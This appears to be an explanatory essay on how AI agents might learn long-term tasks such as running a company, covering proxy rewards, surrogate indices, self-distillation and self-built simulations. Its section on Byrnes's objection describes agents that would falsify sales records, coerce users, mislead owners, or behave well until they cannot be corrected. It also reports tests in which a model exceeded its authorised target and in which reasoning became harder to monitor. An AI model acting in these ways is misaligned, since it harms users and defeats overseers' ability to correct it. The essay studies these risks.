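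This would save a lot of human work and much of the waiting, but it replaces the final outcome with proxies. Strong weekly sales, for example, don't guarantee that a company will survive for five years. The choice of weights also depends on the owner's satisfaction, which is a form of approval if it is judged before the final result. An agent could therefore keep a faulty set of weights in place by persuading the owner that everything was going well.

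Silver and Sutton's best example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, doesn't address the shortage of retries either. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more, which it could check automatically. Silver and Sutton only sketch their user-guided reward and report no experiment with it.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents, argues that this proposal doesn't solve the central safety problem. A powerful agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and daily steps might earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise constantly. An agent running a company could raise its reward by falsifying the sales records. Adjusting the weights on these measures doesn't help if a capable enough agent would do something terrible under every available combination.

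Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before an agent did great harm, much as people revise the goals they set each other. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement, but they accept there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes agrees that developers can correct faulty rewards this way for now. But he expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent could then behave well until nobody could stop it. The correction also comes too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

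Byrnes's argument is about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models first learn from human writing, and he thinks this makes their apparent kindness more trustworthy. Results from late 2026 give each side some support. In one of OpenAI's tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, so developers can still correct some bad behaviour. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor when it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

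Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but he says nobody has one yet. His objection shows that user feedback on the choice of signals isn't enough to make a very capable agent safe, though grounded rewards may still be useful for training.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A developer could also score a company early by predicting how it will turn out. Economists have studied a similar problem with social programmes, whose most important effects can take decades. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data:

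1. In an experiment, researchers give a treatment to some people and record early outcomes, such as employment over the next 18 months.
2. In separate records that cover a longer period, they learn to predict the late outcome from the early ones. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. They calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups.

The estimated effect is then:

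effect on the late outcome = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Suppose that in the records of older companies, each extra percentage point of customers who buy again within three months is associated with $20,000 more profit in year five. If a new policy raises that share by 3 points, then after three months the index gives an estimated gain of $60,000 in year-five profit.

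Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to estimate how early outcomes relate to later ones. The first six quarters of employment data gave a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of data. Matching that precision with the full data would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. The six-quarter estimate is more precise because it excludes later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

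The method depends on three conditions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or in a way that researchers can adjust for. The early outcomes must predict the late one equally well in both sets of data, which is doubtful if people run the companies in one set and AI runs those in the other. Most importantly, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures. Athey and colleagues mention smaller school classes, which may raise later earnings partly by improving skills that test scores don't capture.

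Confounding can also distort the link between early and later results. For example, a founder's rich friends might raise both early sales and profits in year five. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this leads to overestimates and can even make a harmful change look good.

Still, a surrogate index can guide decisions well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which of a business's customers to target. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing approach. Choosing them by the index gave results similar to using revenue over 18 months, although *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this comparison had little statistical power.

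### How optimisation can break the prediction

Like any proxy, the index may stop predicting the outcome once a policy is trained to raise it. For example, even if companies with high early sales usually earn more later, a policy could raise early sales by selling everything at a loss. The index would then predict large profits for a company heading for bankruptcy.

Sigerson and colleagues collected similar cases at a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. One participant described a platform where people who were active after 7 days tended to be active after 60 days. If the platform sends everyone a notification every 7 days, more people will be active after 7 days, but they won't necessarily stay longer. In an experiment, Facebook removed some of its measures against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for some users. After a month, those users were seeing about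 0.4% more posts and other content, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

The experts thought such reversals were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the chance to run more tests outweighs the extra reliability of waiting. This strongly supports using early measures for ordinary product changes. But the experts found that an index of early measures tends to work only for the kind of experiment it came from, and a policy that runs a company for five years could try much stranger things.

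A developer can limit the damage by letting some companies run to the end and using their results to correct the index. The workshop concluded that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The corrections would still arrive years after the policy had learned to exploit the index's mistakes.

### Moving lessons into the weights

An agent that has run a shop for six weeks may have learned useful things that its reward doesn't reflect, such as which supplier delivers late. This knowledge is in its context and is lost when the job ends, unless someone saves it. Patel calls this a waste, because labs spend 30–50% of their compute on serving users, which does little to improve the models.

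Keeping everything in the context would take too much memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token it reads. Six months of work at 100,000 tokens a day would take about 4 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs can store less, but Patel thinks models should also compress what they learn into their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

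One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation, which resembles Cursor's use of hints to correct Composer 2.5, but with six weeks of experience in place of a short hint. The model with that experience in its context is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training pushes the student's choice of each token towards the teacher's. In a common version, the signal is:

signal = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

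Suppose both models have to decide when to order stock for Christmas. The student assigns a 90% probability to November and 10% to October. The teacher, which has seen the late deliveries, assigns 20% to November and 80% to October. The signal is −1.5 for November and +2.1 for October, so the student learns to order earlier. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one result after five years, and nobody has to score the company.

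But distillation also copies any errors the teacher has learned, because it can't check them against outcomes the teacher hasn't seen. If one successful promotion led the teacher to treat discounts as always effective, the student would learn to do the same. The teacher's feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the student is then in a situation the teacher would have avoided. Patel suggests that the teacher could rewrite the attempt from the mistake on.

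He imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs-up and then distil what it learned. That would make approval the test of which lessons to keep, even if the week's work later bankrupted the company.

Cursor already trains a model on data from its deployment and updates it every few hours, but it pools data from many users who all want much the same thing. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no system that learned different skills for different users in this way. A single company produces far less data, and if companies shared a model, what it learned about one company's suppliers might reach that company's competitors.

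Notes are a simpler alternative. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes during long coding jobs and search its earlier work. Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill, and compares using them to learning the saxophone from a previous student's written advice. That seems right for playing an instrument, but a note is enough for remembering that a supplier was late.

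Lambert is wary of the idea. He compares it with video feeds that learn a person's interests within minutes, and worries about giving a company's more powerful system similar access to private conversations. He prefers models that can refer to past chats without changing their weights, or models that learn on the user's own device.

### Practising in a simulation the model builds

A model could also get more practice out of scarce experience by building a simulation of its job and rehearsing in it. Patel calls this "dreaming" and says it is much more speculative than distillation. A user might tell the model to spend a night building a simulation of their company, trying different strategies in it and training on the ones that worked.

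His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practiced for just as long. It needed so little play because it simulated dozens of games for each step it took in the real one. Silver and Sutton propose something similar for everyday life. A health assistant would predict how a recommendation to join a gym might affect someone's sleep and heart rate, then correct its predictions using real measurements.

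Simulations would make it possible to repeat tasks that can't be repeated with a real company. A thousand copies of the policy could start the same simulated bakery with the same loan, and the algorithm could compare their results. This would take little human work if the model could build the simulation by itself. But the policy would learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes, just as a shopping chatbot could learn which televisions its simulator overrates. For example, if the simulated customers accept every price rise, the policy will keep raising prices.

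Mistakes in a simulation of an Atari game can be corrected quickly, because the real game gives a score within seconds. It might take a year of running a real company to find out that its simulated customers were unrealistic, and even then the evidence would come from one company in one market.

Rehearsal also can't supply facts the model has no access to. A model that has already learned about tax rules, contracts and bread ovens could practise combining that knowledge in thousands of ways, and might become much better at running a bakery. But the practice wouldn't reveal whether people in a particular town want another bakery.
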